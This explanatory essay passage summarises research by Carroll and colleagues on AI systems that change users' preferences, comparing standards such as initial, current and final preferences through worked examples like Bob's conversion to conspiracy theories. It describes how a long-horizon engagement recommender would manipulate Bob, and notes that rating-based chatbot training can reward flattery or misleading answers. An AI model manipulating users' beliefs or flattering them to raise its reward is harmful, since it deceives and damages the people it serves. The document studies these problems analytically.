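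The training data were also unusually suitable. They came from 10,000 simulated ten-step histories, half of them from a policy that showed the same mix as the random recommender 80% of the time, so the learned model had plenty of examples of how users develop under nearly random recommendations. Commercial logs contain few such examples, because people would quickly tire of a random feed. Carroll and colleagues also expect real people to change in more complicated ways, for instance because their beliefs about the world change, and capturing this might take far more data.

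### Whose preferences should count

A platform could perfectly forecast how someone's preferences will change and still not know whether the change is good. The penalized objective averages three answers to that question. Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask whether any single answer is right.

In one version of the Markov decision process, the reward for an action depends on the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same action can therefore have several values, one for each state of mind the person might be in. To train a system, designers have to decide which of these values to count.

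In the full version of their example, an AI system can turn Bob into a believer by showing him conspiracy theories, and he returns to his original views if it stops. With his original views, Bob values each round without conspiracy theories at 10 and each round with them at −100. As a believer, he values each round with them at 100 and each round without them at −100. In both cases, he assigns these values regardless of which views he would hold during the round.

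Over five rounds, the system's two main options have the following values, depending on which preferences count:

| Preferences that count | Never show conspiracy theories | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | 50 | −500 |
| His current preferences in each round | 50 | 300 |
| His final preferences | 50 | 500 |

By his current preferences, Bob loses 100 in the first round and gains 100 in each of the next four. His final preferences are those of a believer, so by that standard even the first round was good. Converting him is the best option by his current or final preferences, but terrible by his initial ones.

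A recommender trained on engagement implicitly uses the user's current preferences, because each click reflects what the user prefers at that moment. Such a system would leave Bob alone if it planned only two rounds ahead, but would convert him if it planned three or more. If the rounds continued indefinitely, it would convert him whenever γ exceeded 0.55.

The 2024 paper proves a more general result for a person who can have either of two sets of preferences and can't return to the original set after switching. A system that maximizes reward, judged in each round by the person's preferences at that time, will cause the switch if its horizon is long enough and the average reward per round after the switch is higher than the best possible average without it.

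#### The same numbers with a different story

Most people would probably say that Bob's original preferences should count. But Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. After exercising, she feels energetic and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired, even though she knows she will object at the time.

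Here many people would side with the later Diana, although others would say the trainer should leave her alone when she asks. If the system should protect the original Bob but nudge the tired Diana, no formula that uses only these numbers can get both cases right. The designers would need to include something else, such as whether deception caused the change. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the two cases, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant in advance for a system that deals with politics, hobbies, travel and health.

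The penalized objective from 2022 has the same limitation. With equal weights, it would leave Bob alone because his initial and natural preferences both count heavily against converting him, but for the same reason it would never nudge Diana. Reducing the penalty would help Diana, but the system could then convert Bob. If the initial and natural preferences each had only 0.3 times the weight of the current ones, a system that planned nine or more rounds ahead would do so. Choosing the weights therefore means deciding how much a person's earlier views should limit what happens to them later.

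### Eight standards and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. The table shows what seven of them recommend for Bob, Diana, the clickbait example and Derek, who wants to be a poet but would hate the life. Bob starts with his original views and Diana starts tired. In the clickbait example, the system can show ordinary news or clickbait that makes users lose trust in it. The table leaves out some exceptions on the last step, when there are no later steps to plan for.

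| Preferences that count | Bob | Derek | Clickbait | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Leave alone | Encourage | Show clickbait | Leave alone |
| Natural | Leave alone | Encourage | Show clickbait | Leave alone |
| Current, one step at a time | Leave alone | Encourage | Show clickbait | Leave alone |
| Current, over a long horizon | Convert | Leave alone | Show news | Nudge |
| Final | Convert | Encourage | Show news | Nudge |
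| Current, with no influence allowed | Leave alone | Leave alone | Show news | Leave alone |
| All, with each preferring the result to inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone | Show news | Leave alone |

"Natural" here means the preferences people would have had if the system had done nothing. The first three standards protect Bob but lead to clickbait and to Derek's unhappiness. A system that looks further ahead and judges by current preferences avoids both problems but converts Bob. Judging by final preferences has some appeal because people often understand an experience better afterwards, but it gives a system the most freedom to change the person doing the judging. The researchers compare this standard to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which people judge an answer after reading it. Such training can reward a chatbot for flattering or misleading them.

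The eighth standard is to decide which preferences are correct and use those throughout. One version uses what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. This could handle both Bob and Diana, but someone would have to work out what those preferences are, and nobody can observe a person who is fully informed and free of bias. Even using the correct preferences could lead a system to change a person for the worse, as in Derek's case.

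#### When every version of the person has to agree

The last standard in the table is one of two that Carroll and colleagues propose themselves. A policy passes only if, for every set of preferences the person could come to have,

value of the policy ≥ value of doing nothing

Among the policies that pass, designers choose one that can't be improved according to one set of preferences without becoming worse according to another. This allows influence only when no possible version of the person would rather the system had done nothing.

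The drawback is that the system may never do anything. The original Bob rejects the conspiracy theories and the tired Diana rejects the nudge, so the only acceptable policy in both cases is inaction. That would be a serious problem for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people. Designers of such systems must either accept very little benefit or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues conclude that this trade-off may be unavoidable.

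Their standard can also allow influence that leaves someone less content. In another of their examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, which gives him a value of −1. He always drinks one unit less than his target. An AI system can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. He now drinks the right amount by his original preferences, and his anxious self also prefers two units to one, so every version of Charlie approves. But his worry and higher target reduce the value by his current preferences to −5. The researchers call the example somewhat implausible and mark the result as hard to judge. Universal approval doesn't rule out leaving someone worse off by the preferences they hold at the time, because the standard compares outcomes separately under each set of preferences.

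A feed always has to show something, so it is also unclear what "doing nothing" means for a recommender. It could mean a chronological feed, random posts, another company's recommender or no platform at all. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, reasoning that a site that ranks posts by users' votes would show it by default. They acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default instead, the two cautious standards could give different answers.

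### Objections and other answers

Someone who favors current preferences could object that, if the numbers are right, converting Bob is best because he suffers once and then benefits for as long as the system continues. If that seems wrong, perhaps his original objection should have been scored far below −100.

Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument assumes one can add up a person's well-being over time and compare the scores of different selves, both of which philosophers dispute. Strengthening the original Bob's objection wouldn't settle the matter either. If he could strengthen it enough to prevent his conversion, the believing Bob could raise his own score in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

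Another objection is that Bob's preferences may not have changed. He may always have wanted to know the truth and only acquired false beliefs about what it is. George Stigler and Gary Becker similarly argued in 1977 that economists should explain behavior by changes in people's circumstances, not in their tastes. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change in belief generally shouldn't count as a change in preference. A system could judge outcomes as the person would with correct beliefs, which would protect Bob while still allowing Diana to be nudged. But current methods can't reliably separate beliefs from tastes, moods and habits in someone's behavior, and somebody would still have to decide which beliefs are correct.

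Philosophers have also debated how to judge nudges, attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. As Carroll and colleagues recount, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off as they themselves judge it afterwards. By that test, Bob's conversion would be legitimate. Richard Pettigrew replied in 2022 that a manipulative nudge may create the approval that is supposed to justify it, and suggested that people should approve both before and after the nudge. The requirement that every version of a person agree extends his idea to a series of actions. Pettigrew had earlier proposed that people facing life-changing decisions should take a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves want. The penalized objective does something similar, and it is likewise unclear how to set its weights.

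The essay *static vs dynamic alignment*, written for a research project with the Oxford Future Impact Group, argues that an AI system should follow what a person wants now instead of what they wanted when the system was trained. This would let a user who once asked her assistant to refuse all requests for unhealthy food change her mind and order a burger.

How such a system would treat Bob depends on how "present wishes" is defined. If it planned to satisfy whatever he would want in each later round, it would convert him. If it planned only by what he wants today and updated its plan whenever his wishes changed, it would not convert him, but if he became a believer for some other reason, it would work to keep him one.

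Carroll and colleagues suggest that people could also express preferences about their own future preferences, which their model doesn't represent separately. When she felt energetic, Diana could tell her trainer to ignore the complaints she made when tired. A video service could let someone ask for help developing a taste for documentaries, and would then have a reason to count that change as a success. Such requests would be better evidence of what people want than their clicks are. But Bob, once he was a believer, could also ask the system to keep him one, and the service would still have to decide whether to treat his request like Diana's.
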